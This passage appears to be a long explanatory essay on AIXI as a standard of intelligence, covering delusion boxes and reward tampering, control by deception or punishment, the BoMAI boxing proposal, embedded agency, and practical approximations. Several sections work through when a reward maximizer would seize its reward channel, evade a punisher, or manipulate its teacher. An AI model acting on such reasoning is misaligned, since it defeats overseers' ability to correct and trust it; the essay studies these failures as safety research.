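A defender can reply that AIXI is right to use the box, since AIXI is defined to maximize reward and the box provides more of it. One of the anonymous specialists who commented on Bensinger's criticisms said that hacking the reward is fine from AIXI's perspective as long as the robot isn't destroyed soon afterwards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) likewise calls taking over the reward "the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

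Hutter had earlier been more hopeful, predicting that an AIXI robot would avoid drugs because of the risk of an early death, though the same line referred readers to Ring and Orseau. That risk deters the agent only if death would come soon enough. With 100 steps left in the example, the box is still better than honest work if the agent survives for more than 70 steps after setting it up. The box itself doesn't create this risk for Ring and Orseau's agent. They note that, unlike a human drug user, the agent can still reason and receive information from the world, since it needs to change only the reward.

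Accepting the verdict also affects what AIXI's intelligence score means. Genewein and colleagues note that the Legg-Hutter score covers all computable environments and tasks, so worlds with delusion boxes count towards it. An agent that declines to use the box in such a world collects 0.7 per step instead of 1, which lowers its score.

This is not absurd if "intelligence" means skill at getting whatever one is after. We can call a burglar clever without wanting anyone to imitate him. So AIXI could remain a good definition of intelligence and an upper bound on reward even though it uses the box. But it is a poor target for practical programs, because the better a program approximates AIXI, the better it should be at finding and using such shortcuts. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, because it will eventually turn to its reward signal instead.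 The question also matters in practice for reinforcement learning in general. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, asks whether sufficiently capable agents will always find such shortcuts, and says that the answer affects how far the method can be scaled.

A defender who accepts the verdict therefore concedes that AIXI is a standard only for maximizing the reward it receives. Whether we would want that behaviour depends on how securely the reward is tied to something we care about.

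### Relying on whoever controls the reward

The same specialist thought that the designers could secure this tie, at least at first, by punishing early attempts at tampering and deceiving AIXI about the consequences. On this view, it helps that AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually behave almost optimally in every environment, because it may never discover what it would gain by tampering.

Deception could work for a long time. For example, an agent with 100 steps left may believe that the box could be a trap that gives 0 reward forever. If it thinks the chance of this is more than about 29%, it values the box at less than the 70 it would get by working, so it keeps working. It then never discovers that the belief is false, unless it learns this another way, such as by studying how its sensors work. This would not protect an asymptotically optimal agent, because the best attainable value includes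 the box's reward, and an agent that approaches that value must eventually use the box or something equally rewarding. The specialist thought there were ways to keep AIXI under control indefinitely, but that doing so over long periods might be very hard in practice.

Punishment works only before the box is running, because afterwards the box replaces whatever reward the person sends. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left, and a person catches 90% of attempts during the set-up and responds with ten further steps of zero reward, after which the agent goes back to work. A single attempt is worth about 722 to the agent, and honest work throughout is worth 700, so it makes the attempt. If the person withheld all reward after catching an attempt, a 30% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the agent. But carrying out that threat would leave the agent with no reason to work.

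The person is also part of the environment. Hutter's 2012 list of things an AIXI robot might do includes manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward. This would achieve the same result as a delusion box without changing the sensors.

Another difficulty is that honest work doesn't teach the agent what the reward is for. Suppose a person sends a reward whenever the dishes are clean. One hypothesis is that clean dishes cause reward, and another is that the signal from the person's transmitter does. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and that no observation can refute this. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until someone sends the signal while the dishes are dirty. Years of clean dishes therefore don't lower the probability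 that tampering would produce reward, and in the example a probability of 4.8% is enough to make the agent tamper.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove the motive. Their agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. Anything it sets in motion outside can take effect only after the episode's last reward, so it gains nothing by seizing power there. A human mentor does its exploring, less often over time. They prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor, assuming that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

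The proposal depends on the room as well as the short horizon. If the agent could set up a delusion box inside the room in two steps, then by the earlier arithmetic an episode with seven steps left would be long enough to make this worthwhile. AIXI maximizes reward over its whole future, but designers get better behaviour from BoMAI by making it ignore most of its future, or from other agents by deceiving them. In both cases they want an agent that falls short of AIXI in some respect, which is odd if AIXI is the standard of good behaviour.

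Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose code is part of the environment, which can rewrite it. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code, because nothing else threatens its reward. Anyone who might rewrite the code is then a danger to the agent. This part of their argument puts the agent inside the world, so a defender can object that it is no longer about AIXI as a standard. But the case against relying on the person who gives the rewards doesn't depend on this part.

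### Valuing knowledge instead of reward

Another option is to keep AIXI's way of learning and planning but have it maximize something other than reward. The goal-seeking agent shows that this won't help if the new aim depends only on percepts, since the box can fake those as easily as it fakes a reward.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent whose goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't need someone or something to supply rewards. It is also strongly asymptotically optimal by its own measure of success, for some ways of weighing the future. An agent that values only information doesn't have to balance exploring against collecting reward.

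What such an agent learns can be measured by how improbable its percepts were or by how much they changed the weights of its hypotheses. As Leike notes, the two measures agree if all environments in the class are deterministic, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action A shows one of four pictures at random in both, and action B shows a picture that reveals which environment the agent is in. Action A always produces 2 bits of surprise, while action B produces 1 bit the first time and none after that. An agent that seeks surprise will choose A forever and never learn which environment it is in. An agent that seeks information will choose B, because B gives it 1 bit and A gives it none.

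*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this weakness as distraction by noise. This also weakens Ring and Orseau's favourable verdict on their agent, which seeks improbable percepts. Their box can only swap one percept for another according to a table, but if it could generate random percepts, the agent would have a reason to use it. The information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) does not count noise as information. It also avoids traps and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

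Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general intelligence in our world. But people could get such an agent to wash the dishes only by making dishwashing informative, and its aim gives it no reason to spare the things it experiments on. Hibbard objects that this aim is too specialized for the many purposes people design agents for. A defender who adopts the knowledge-seeking agent as the standard avoids constant self-deception, since the agent has no use for it, but gives up the claim that one standard covers every task.

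### Valuing the state of the world

Hibbard proposes instead that the agent learn a model of the world and value the state of the world as the model represents it. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing. A film on television also changes what he sees, but not what he believes about the dogs.

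In one of his two worked examples, the world contains an on-off switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch's present position. It normally sees the switch, so it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also turn on a delusion box that shows it any position it likes, but then it no longer knows the switch's real position and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. A reward-seeking agent that received its score as part of the percept would use the same box to display a score of 1 at every step.

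Hibbard proved a result of this kind for his other example, but only for an agent that has already learned the correct model. He argues less formally that the agent is very likely to learn it. He also proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent would not rewrite its own aims to make the box attractive, because it judges any change by its current aims. The same proof applies to a reward-seeking agent, which would have no reason to give up its interest in reward.

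His method gives the agent a reason to keep its observations accurate only when it needs them. In a deterministic world that it already understands perfectly, the agent gains nothing from further observation, so it loses nothing by using the box. A wrong model is also dangerous, but Hibbard answers in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as picking up a pistol to dry their hair.

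The larger drawback is a loss of generality. Designers have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, and the agent must then find something in the model that fits the description. Hibbard thinks this is feasible for agents in the physical world, where designers know that there are people, businesses and dishes. He says it is impossible if nothing is known about the environment, which is the case AIXI was meant for. A reward avoids the problem because it is a number that the agent can recognize in any world, but a delusion box can also produce that number.

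### A utility for every history

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide range of aims. They replace total reward with a utility function $u$, which gives a value to each complete history of actions and percepts. The best policy is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\xi^\pi\bigl[u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots)\bigr],$$

the one with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture. The original AIXI is the special case in which $u$ adds up discounted rewards. One of their motives is that an AIXI that maximizes reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form the rewards took.

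They prove that a best policy exists if $u$ is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist. In their example, an agent gets $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Designers also have to decide what utility to assign to a history that breaks off. They can give it a utility of its own or, as Wyeth and Hutter propose, treat what would have followed as unknown and assume the worst. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, assuming the worst gives AIXI's usual values.

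A utility function over histories can rule out the delusion box, because the history includes the agent's actions. In the earlier example, if each step of honest work counts for 0.7 and each step with the box running counts for 0, then with 100 steps left, honest work is worth 70 and the box nothing. But writing this function requires knowing which actions turn on the box. In AIXI's hypothesis class, the actions that turn on a box in one environment may wash the dishes in another. To write a utility function that works in both, the designers need a way to tell from the history which environment the agent is in and whether the dishes there are clean. This is the problem Hibbard left to them.

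Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a user might specify the utility function separately from the rest of the agent. This makes AIXI easier to defend as a standard, because it becomes a standard for pursuing an aim under uncertainty, and the aim need not be reward. But until someone supplies the aim, we can no longer use the standard to judge whether an agent should use the delusion box.

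## The charge that the idealization removes the real problem

AIXI's main critics often reason about agents with unlimited computing power themselves and think this is a good way to start on a hard problem, so their objection is not that nobody can build AIXI. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger objects to the Cartesian boundary and not to uncomputability, so the reply that AIXI is a standard and not a design does not answer his objection. He and his colleagues at MIRI think the standard itself leaves out what most needs explaining, which is how an agent should reason and choose when it is part of the world.

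### Solving the problem with unlimited computing first

Yudkowsky's article *unbounded analysis* describes the critics' method, which is to ask what a program would do if it had as much computing power as it needed, even if no physical computer could supply it. His main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and another 47 years passed before a practical program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. But Shannon understood what a chess program has to do, which Poe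 had not.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less, and is probably confused about what the problem is.

Soares turned this into a way of choosing research topics when he explained MIRI's approach in 2015. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter and noted that nobody knows what program would make it produce as much diamond as possible. But we know how to make such a computer answer questions about pictures, given a box that presents the pictures and questions and scores the answers. The program would be a bounded version of AIXI, an idea Soares credits to Legg and Hutter. He adds that people don't work out such solutions in order to run them. Deep Blue never searched the whole game, and DeepMind isn't trying to implement AIXI, although its founders took the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four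 signs that the time was right to begin.

Soares thus draws the distinction between a standard and a design himself, in AIXI's favour. He drew it again after Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer complained that an algorithm in the papers would take exponential time. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He said it was starting from uncomputable theories like Solomonoff's and working inwards, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress.

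Another reviewer expected that real agents would rely on rules of thumb and so would not be affected by MIRI's problems in logic. Soares answered that if the rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He was discussing how agents reason about themselves in logic, but the same argument explains why the critics care about faults in an agent nobody will ever run.

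### Sliding blocks and stopping cars

Yudkowsky distinguishes unlimited computing power from what he calls "unrealism". An unrealistic agent may know its environment perfectly, be able to simulate all of it, live in a world that waits for it to move, or be separate from that world except for its inputs and outputs. AIXI doesn't know its environment at the start, but it has the other three features. Yudkowsky doesn't object to these features in general, because a simple setting can expose a confusion that a realistic one would hide, but he does object when the simplification removes the confusing part.

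Two examples from physics help to tell the difference. A block sliding down a 30-degree slope accelerates at $g(\sin 30° - \mu\cos 30°)$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A car braking from speed $v$ on a level road travels $v^2/(2\mu g)$ before stopping.

| Friction $\mu$ | Acceleration of the block | Stopping distance from 20 metres per second |
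|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.05 m/s² | about 200 m |
| 0.01 | 4.82 m/s² | about 2 km |
| 0.001 | 4.89 m/s² | about 20 km |
| 0 | 4.90 m/s² | The car never stops |

If there is only a little friction, ignoring it gives nearly the right answer for the block, and a physicist who needs more accuracy can add it back. Philosophers of science call this a Galilean idealization, after Galileo's way of studying motion. The car problem has no frictionless answer to refine. An engineer who assumed a frictionless road could not even compare two sets of brakes, since neither would ever stop the car. The assumption is the same in both cases, so we can't judge an idealization without knowing what question it is meant to help answer.

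Yudkowsky gives an example from MIRI's own work, in which an agent wants to build a successor that keeps its goals. Assuming that the agent can simulate exactly what its successor will do removes the interesting question of how to trust a mind one can't fully predict. It also means that the agent must be larger than its successor, so it can never build an equal. He regards it as a warning sign when a paper based on such an assumption is very easy to write. The remedy is to say exactly what the simplification removed and require the next solution to include it.

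He also warns that adding a term to AIXI's expected reward to cover all effects that alter or destroy the agent's computer only names the problem, unless someone explains how to calculate the term. According to Yudkowsky, a fairly simple program with unlimited computing power should act superintelligently as long as an impermeable barrier separates it from its environment, but nobody knows what program to write once the barrier leaks.

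### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes what lies behind the barrier by comparing two players. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and though he may not know which one it is, he knows what each would do after any series of button presses. He never has to think about himself.

Emmy is inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. No controller or screen separates her from it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can break, or she can try to improve them. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and treat AIXI as a good theory of how such agents work.

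In "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant admit to setting up AIXI "as a bit of a foil". But they also call it an inspiration, because it makes them feel that they really understand Alexei, and they want to understand Emmy as well. They don't treat AIXI as a strawman, since they credit it with solving the problem it addresses and object only that Emmy's problem is different.

They also warn that Emmy's difficulties are entangled. For instance, being smaller than the world is both a limit on her computing power and a result of being inside it. This makes it harder to accept one of AIXI's idealizations and reject the other, as the critics want to do.

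### Unlimited computation

When the question is which action is best, assuming unlimited computation is somewhat like ignoring friction on a slope. More computing does lead towards the ideal answer, at least for the limit computable version of AIXI. But a physicist can estimate the error from ignoring friction, and nobody can do this for the limits on computation.

The idealization does worse on questions about how to manage with limited computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide how long to think, or guess the result of a calculation it hasn't finished, as mathematicians do when they bet on an unproved conjecture. Soares says the existing theories of ideal induction don't explain how to make such guesses, and MIRI has put much of its effort into working out how.

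Self-improvement is a more awkward case for the critics, because the symptom they cite comes at least partly from the idealization they themselves use. Bensinger lists AIXI's lack of interest in upgrading its own hardware as a symptom of its Cartesianism. Wyeth answers that AIXI specifies optimal intelligence, which leaves nothing to improve. A faster processor would not help an agent that is already infinitely fast. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how a version of AIXI that can reason about agents like itself would treat self-improvement, because that version still has unlimited computing power.

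Some commenters on MIRI's essay thought that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to study the wrong problems. Soares asks how the diamond-making agent could keep its goal after discovering that carbon atoms consist of smaller particles. One commenter suspected that only an agent with a single true model of everything would face this puzzle in this form. A limited agent would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and its designers would have to keep those models consistent with each other.

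Soares argued in the same discussion that researchers shouldn't give up on general principles too early. He gave the example of programmers in the 1970s, who wrote elaborate rules for reasoning about uncertain facts until Judea Pearl and others found a general method based on probability that replaced many of those rules. Another commenter disputed this history, saying that hand-written rules survived in most fields until neural networks displaced them.

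This dispute is about how to do research on AI, and AIXI's defenders and critics are on the same side of it. Both assume unlimited computing power when they ask what the best action would be, so both overlook the same questions.

### A leaky boundary

The assumption of a Cartesian boundary needs its own test. Suppose that the world disturbs the agent's computation with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever the agent does. The chance that the computation stays untouched for $m$ steps is $0.999^m$, which is about 0.90 for 100 steps, 0.37 for 1,000 steps and 0.007 for 5,000 steps. Treating the agent as sealed off from the world is therefore reasonable for a task of 100 steps but not for one of 5,000.

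A defender will say that engineers can shield the computer. To get back to a 90% chance over 5,000 steps, they would have to reduce the rate to about 0.00002, a fiftieth of what it was, which is possible in principle.

The mathematics supports the defender here. Let $\delta$ be the rate and $D = 1-(1-\delta)^m$ the probability of at least one disturbance in $m$ steps, and scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ if nothing disturbs it, and $W^\pi$ its expected reward if something does. Its overall expected reward is then

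$$V_\delta^\pi = (1-D)\,V^\pi + D\,W^\pi.$$

The policy that is best without disturbances has the highest first term, and its second term is at most $D$ below any rival's. Over 100 steps at the original rate, it therefore falls short of the best possible policy by at most 0.095, and this bound shrinks to zero as the shielding improves. Idealizing the boundary is then like ignoring friction on the slope.

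This calculation depends on $D$ being the same for every policy. The critic replies that the agent's own choices set the rate. Suppose the agent can work carefully, or work faster and overheat its computer. It has 5,000 steps, and the first disturbance ends all later reward.

| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of disturbance per step | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
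| Expected total if we ignore disturbances | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Expected total with disturbances | 2,439 | 596 |
| Expected total if shielding divides both rates by 100 | 2,499 | 2,926 |

Someone who treats the boundary as a harmless simplification will recommend the fast way and lose about three-quarters of the reward. Good shielding makes the recommendation right again, which supports the defender. But shielding does not help against an agent that can open the case and remove it. The simplification is harmless only if the engineers can keep the rate low whatever the agent does.

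Soares makes a similar assumption when he calls the box that scores answers about pictures "indestructible". His program judges plans only by the scores its hypotheses predict. If it could break the box open, he says, the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to do that and make the box show top marks forever. That agent would tamper with the scorer rather than its own computer, but it would find the weak point in the same way. Cosmic rays hit circuits at random, but a program that searches through all possible plans will find any weakness that raises its predicted score. A low rate of disturbance in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that the rate will stay low.

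AIXI itself doesn't have to ignore disturbances. With suitable experience, it may work carefully because it gives enough weight to worlds in which the fast way of working ends all reward. But none of its hypotheses exactly describes damage that changes how it chooses.

### Choosing from the inside

AIXI's formula takes each possible action as an input and compares the results. The action Emmy will take is one more fact about the world she is trying to predict, so it is hard to say what it means for her to compare it with actions she won't take.

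Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose an agent knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. With enough time, the agent can find a proof of that statement and take the five because of it. The proof is valid, so thinking for longer doesn't help. An agent that uses probabilities has a different problem, because it must divide by zero to work out what to expect from an action it is certain not to take.

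It may seem that a little uncertainty would solve the problem, since a real agent can never be sure that its hardware will work. In another of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path pays 5, and the right path pays 10 to a healthy agent but 0 to a damaged one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of damage. If the agent judges the right path by the cases in which it would take it, then

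$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid\text{right}] \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\times 0}{\varepsilon} \;=\; 0 \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

The agent keeps going left for 5. Better shielding might reduce $\varepsilon$ from one in a thousand to one in a billion, but the agent would still estimate the right path's value at 0. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the calculation breaks down. The estimate never approaches 10, the value an agent would calculate if it treated its action as a free input. For this question, assuming the boundary is like assuming a frictionless road for the braking car.

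The agent could force itself to try every action now and then. Demski and Garrabrant say that this can teach it what its actions do if similar situations recur often enough. It is a poor way to learn about actions the agent can take only once.

A defender can draw the opposite conclusion. AIXI takes the ten-dollar bill without trouble because its actions come from outside the world, so "what would happen if I did this?" always has an answer. The boundary between agent and world makes the comparison of actions well defined, and an agent without that boundary needs another way to define the comparison.

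Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions together with its percepts, shows what can go wrong. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it treats an action as evidence about the world, giving more weight to programs that would have predicted that action. A world that copies its actions back can mislead it, whereas the probability that AIXI's own mixture assigns to the correct percepts in that world never falls below some fixed positive number. Predicting its own actions also does not ensure that joint AIXI belongs to its own hypothesis class. Membership would require it to be lower semicomputable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says it probably is not.

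### Roughly right but not exact

Wyeth, AIXI's most active defender in these debates, doesn't rely on the strawman charge. He first presented his replies as rebuttals of nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough, and he agrees that AIXI's dualism is philosophically troubling.

He does object to leaving the matter there. Even critics usually accept that AIXI is an excellent theory for a restricted setting. If so, he argues, the exact reasons it fails outside that setting are worth knowing, because they may show when the corresponding problems will arise in real systems. He compares this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where researchers routinely prove theorems about the obstacles they meet.

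The work on joint AIXI supports him. Most people had assumed without proof that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter could prove failure only when an adversary picks the actions. The informal criticism had not made this limit clear.

Wyeth also says that no other available approach deals with embedding either. The usual training of large language models does nothing about it, yet many people expect such systems to become generally intelligent. He asks why a small modification shouldn't be enough for AIXI if engineers can work around the problem in those systems.

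This is a fair question to ask anyone who prefers another existing approach, but MIRI's researchers don't claim to have one. It also shifts the discussion from standards to designs. A machine can cope with being part of the world without any theory of the best behaviour there, just as people learned to stop carts before they had a theory of friction.

Xia makes a similar objection in Bensinger's dialogue, calling the advice to be "more naturalistic" a slogan and not an algorithm. If nothing better than AIXI is possible, Xia says, its limitations are not much of a flaw. Rob grants that his alternative is informal and may be worse, but says this wouldn't make AIXI any less flawed. He is right if a standard has to specify what would be best for an agent in the world. But if no such standard can exist, he is asking for something that even unlimited computing could not provide, and his own test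 gives him no reason to count its absence as a flaw in AIXI.

### What survives of the strawman charge

If people held that AIXI is a complete account of ideal intelligence, the critics aren't attacking a strawman, whether or not Hutter planned to build it. They had some reason to think people held this view. Bensinger quotes Hutter's 2005 book, which presents the theory as a formal solution to the problem of acting with an unknown goal in an unknown environment. He also quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who asked in 2007 whether Solomonoff's predictors could be used to build an optimal AI and answered that they could. If someone announces a solution to the whole problem, critics are entitled to point out what it leaves out.

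Defenders of AIXI have a stronger case against the critics' more vivid predictions. To predict that AIXI would drop the anvil, the critics had to fill in details that the formula does not settle. They seldom stated these details, and a defender can fairly complain that they chose the ones that made AIXI look worst. But the anvil is only an illustration, and the point about choosing from inside the world doesn't depend on it.

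A defender can also narrow the claim and say that AIXI may be a standard only for agents whose environment cannot alter their decision-making process. For these agents, the boundary between agent and environment is part of the problem as posed, so assuming it removes nothing from the problem. Anyone who then faults AIXI for not being a theory of Emmy is attacking a strawman. But the narrower standard applies to a physical machine only as an approximation, and the machine's engineers have to show that none of the actions it can choose will lead to such a change.

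Yudkowsky regards AIXI as a watershed because it was exact. When someone pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they hadn't meant that. Defenders can still make that reply to the anvil problem, because the formula doesn't specify what counts as the agent's action when its body does something else.

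## What the standard says to agents that fall short of it

Even an agent whose surroundings never interfere with its computation has limited time and memory, so it cannot follow AIXI exactly. AIXI helps the designers of such an agent only if they can use it to work out what to aim for instead. Chess programmers use minimax this way. Hutter and his colleagues have tried to use AIXI similarly, first with AIXI*tl*, which has an optimality theorem but takes far too long to run, and later with a program that learned small games on an ordinary computer.

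### AIXI*tl*

In 2003 Hutter worked out and rejected the obvious way to scale AIXI down, which is to keep its formula but drop every program longer than $l$ bits or slower than $t$ steps. In chess, the resulting agent would play better than any program that searches by brute force in time $t$, but it would take about $2^l$ times as long. Brute-force programs that have to move within a reasonable time play very badly anyway.

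AIXI*tl* searches for good policies instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and returns an action together with a number $w$, its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXI*tl* takes the action that comes with the highest estimate, so a bad program could win simply by returning a huge number. Hutter therefore admits a program $p$ only with a proof that it never overestimates:

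$$w_k^p \;\le\; V_\xi^p(h_{<k}) \quad\text{for every step } k \text{ and every history } h_{<k}.$$

The right-hand side is the program's expected future reward under the universal mixture. The whole procedure then runs as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, check which strings are valid proofs that some program never overestimates, and keep those programs.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
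3. Allow each remaining program $t$ steps per action. If it takes longer, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
4. Run all the programs on the history so far and carry out the action with the highest estimate.
5. Add the new percept to the history and run the programs again.

Suppose four programs are short and fast enough.

| Program | Expected future reward | Its estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
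| A | 60 | 55 | Admitted, but not chosen |
| B | 70 | 65 | Chosen |
| C | 80 | 40 | Admitted, but not chosen |
| D | 30 | 90 | Not admitted, because it overestimates |

AIXI*tl* follows B, although C would do better. Hutter's theorem says that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than every program that meets the limits on length, time and proof, meaning that its estimate is always at least as high as theirs. The theorem therefore ranks programs by how much reward they can prove they will get, and a program that acts very well by rules of thumb, without a proof, may do better than AIXI*tl*. Hutter doubts that a complex program could find good actions without justifying them in some way, but he admits that the justification might not turn into a good estimate within a reasonable time. He also notes that AIXI*tl* may switch programs halfway through a plan, which can go wrong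 in the same way as one chess player taking over another's game.

Choosing each action takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ computation steps. A computer that performed a billion steps per second and gave each program a million of them would spend one millisecond per program.

| Maximum length $l$ | Possible programs | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About 1 million | About 17 minutes |
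| 100 bits | About $1.3\times10^{30}$ | About $4\times10^{19}$ years |

The second figure is roughly three billion times the age of the universe. Even the 20-bit version would never reach its first action, because it must first check the proofs, which takes about $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ more steps. For proofs of only 100 bits, too short to prove anything useful about a program, checking would take about $4\times10^{17}$ years on the same computer.

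One of Hutter's examples shows what the standard lacks for a limited agent. Many encrypted messages are safe only because finding the prime factors of a very large number takes too long. AIXI would decrypt them easily, since the public key determines the factors and AIXI has unlimited time to find them. AIXI*tl* could do so only after an impractically long start-up phase. Hutter regards separating how much data an agent needs from how much computing it needs as a key insight of the theory. But a designer with a real computer mostly needs help with the computing, and for that AIXI*tl* offers only exhaustive search.

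Hutter says he has moved the problem of artificial intelligence to a different level, reducing it to "(mere) computational questions". He suggests deriving narrower models from AIXI, much as statisticians used Solomonoff's theory to derive practical methods for choosing between models. He also recommends giving a practical program special-purpose methods from the start.

### A program that learned small games

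*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) followed the first suggestion. It replaced AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history, and gave simpler trees more weight. For planning, it replaced the search through all possible futures with a random sample of them.

In tests, the program played nine small games without being told the rules. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Others included tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it. The largest was a version of Pac-Man in a 17-by-17 maze, where the program could see only its immediate surroundings.

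In another game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The player can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the player should expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 from opening the door that seems safer. If listening again gives the same answer, the probability of being right rises to about 97% and the expected reward to about 6.7. A good player therefore listens at least twice before opening a door, and the program had to discover this from its rewards.

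The approximation is drastic. Each step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits to record, and the trees used at most the last 96 bits, which is fewer than four steps. The program planned four steps ahead by sampling 500 futures, whereas a complete search would have to consider up to $2^{104}$, or about $2\times10^{31}$, combinations of actions and percepts. Veness and colleagues compared the program with two earlier learning programs and called the results encouraging. The experiments now matter mainly as history, because they were the first to show that AIXI could lead to a program that runs.

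The program also explores differently from AIXI, which tries something new only if it expects the information to increase its reward. Planning only a few steps ahead misses most of that benefit, so Veness and colleagues made the program act at random, very often at first and then less and less. In Pac-Man it still chose about 37% of its actions at random after 100,000 steps. This is fine in a game that restarts whenever a ghost catches the player. A robot that began this way with four actions, one of them fatal, would survive about four steps on average.

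The theoretical guarantee has the same limit. Veness and colleagues argue, though by their own account not quite rigorously, that the program's average reward can approach the best possible if every situation can keep recurring. An anvil that destroys the robot violates this condition.

Veness and colleagues do not think their work turns AIXI into a design, even though their paper is about building an agent. They state the defence plainly, calling AIXI "by no means an algorithmic solution" and, as Hutter does elsewhere, comparing it with minimax.

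Their program partly supports them. Its search method and predictor both adapt existing techniques, and AIXI supplied the specification for combining them, so it served as a target rather than a blueprint. But the program also kept AIXI's Cartesian boundary. This does no harm in Pac-Man, because nothing in the game can affect the processor, but it would matter in a robot.

### Neth's dilemma

An approximation may also lose the property that made the original attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers two familiar objections to Solomonoff's theory: its predictions depend on the reference machine, and nobody can compute them. Supporters reply that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies do not work together, because the approximations do not always converge.

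The exact priors converge because no two of them differ too much. For any two machines there is a positive constant $c$ such that the first machine's prior gives every string of data at least $c$ times the probability that the second's gives it. So neither prior rules out anything that the other allows. For two priors $p$ and $p'$ of this kind, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 says that

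$$\sup_A\,\bigl|\,p(A\mid E_n)-p'(A\mid E_n)\,\bigr| \to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

with probability 1 according to the priors themselves. Here $E_n$ stands for the first $n$ observed bits and $A$ for any event, so even the largest disagreement shrinks to nothing.

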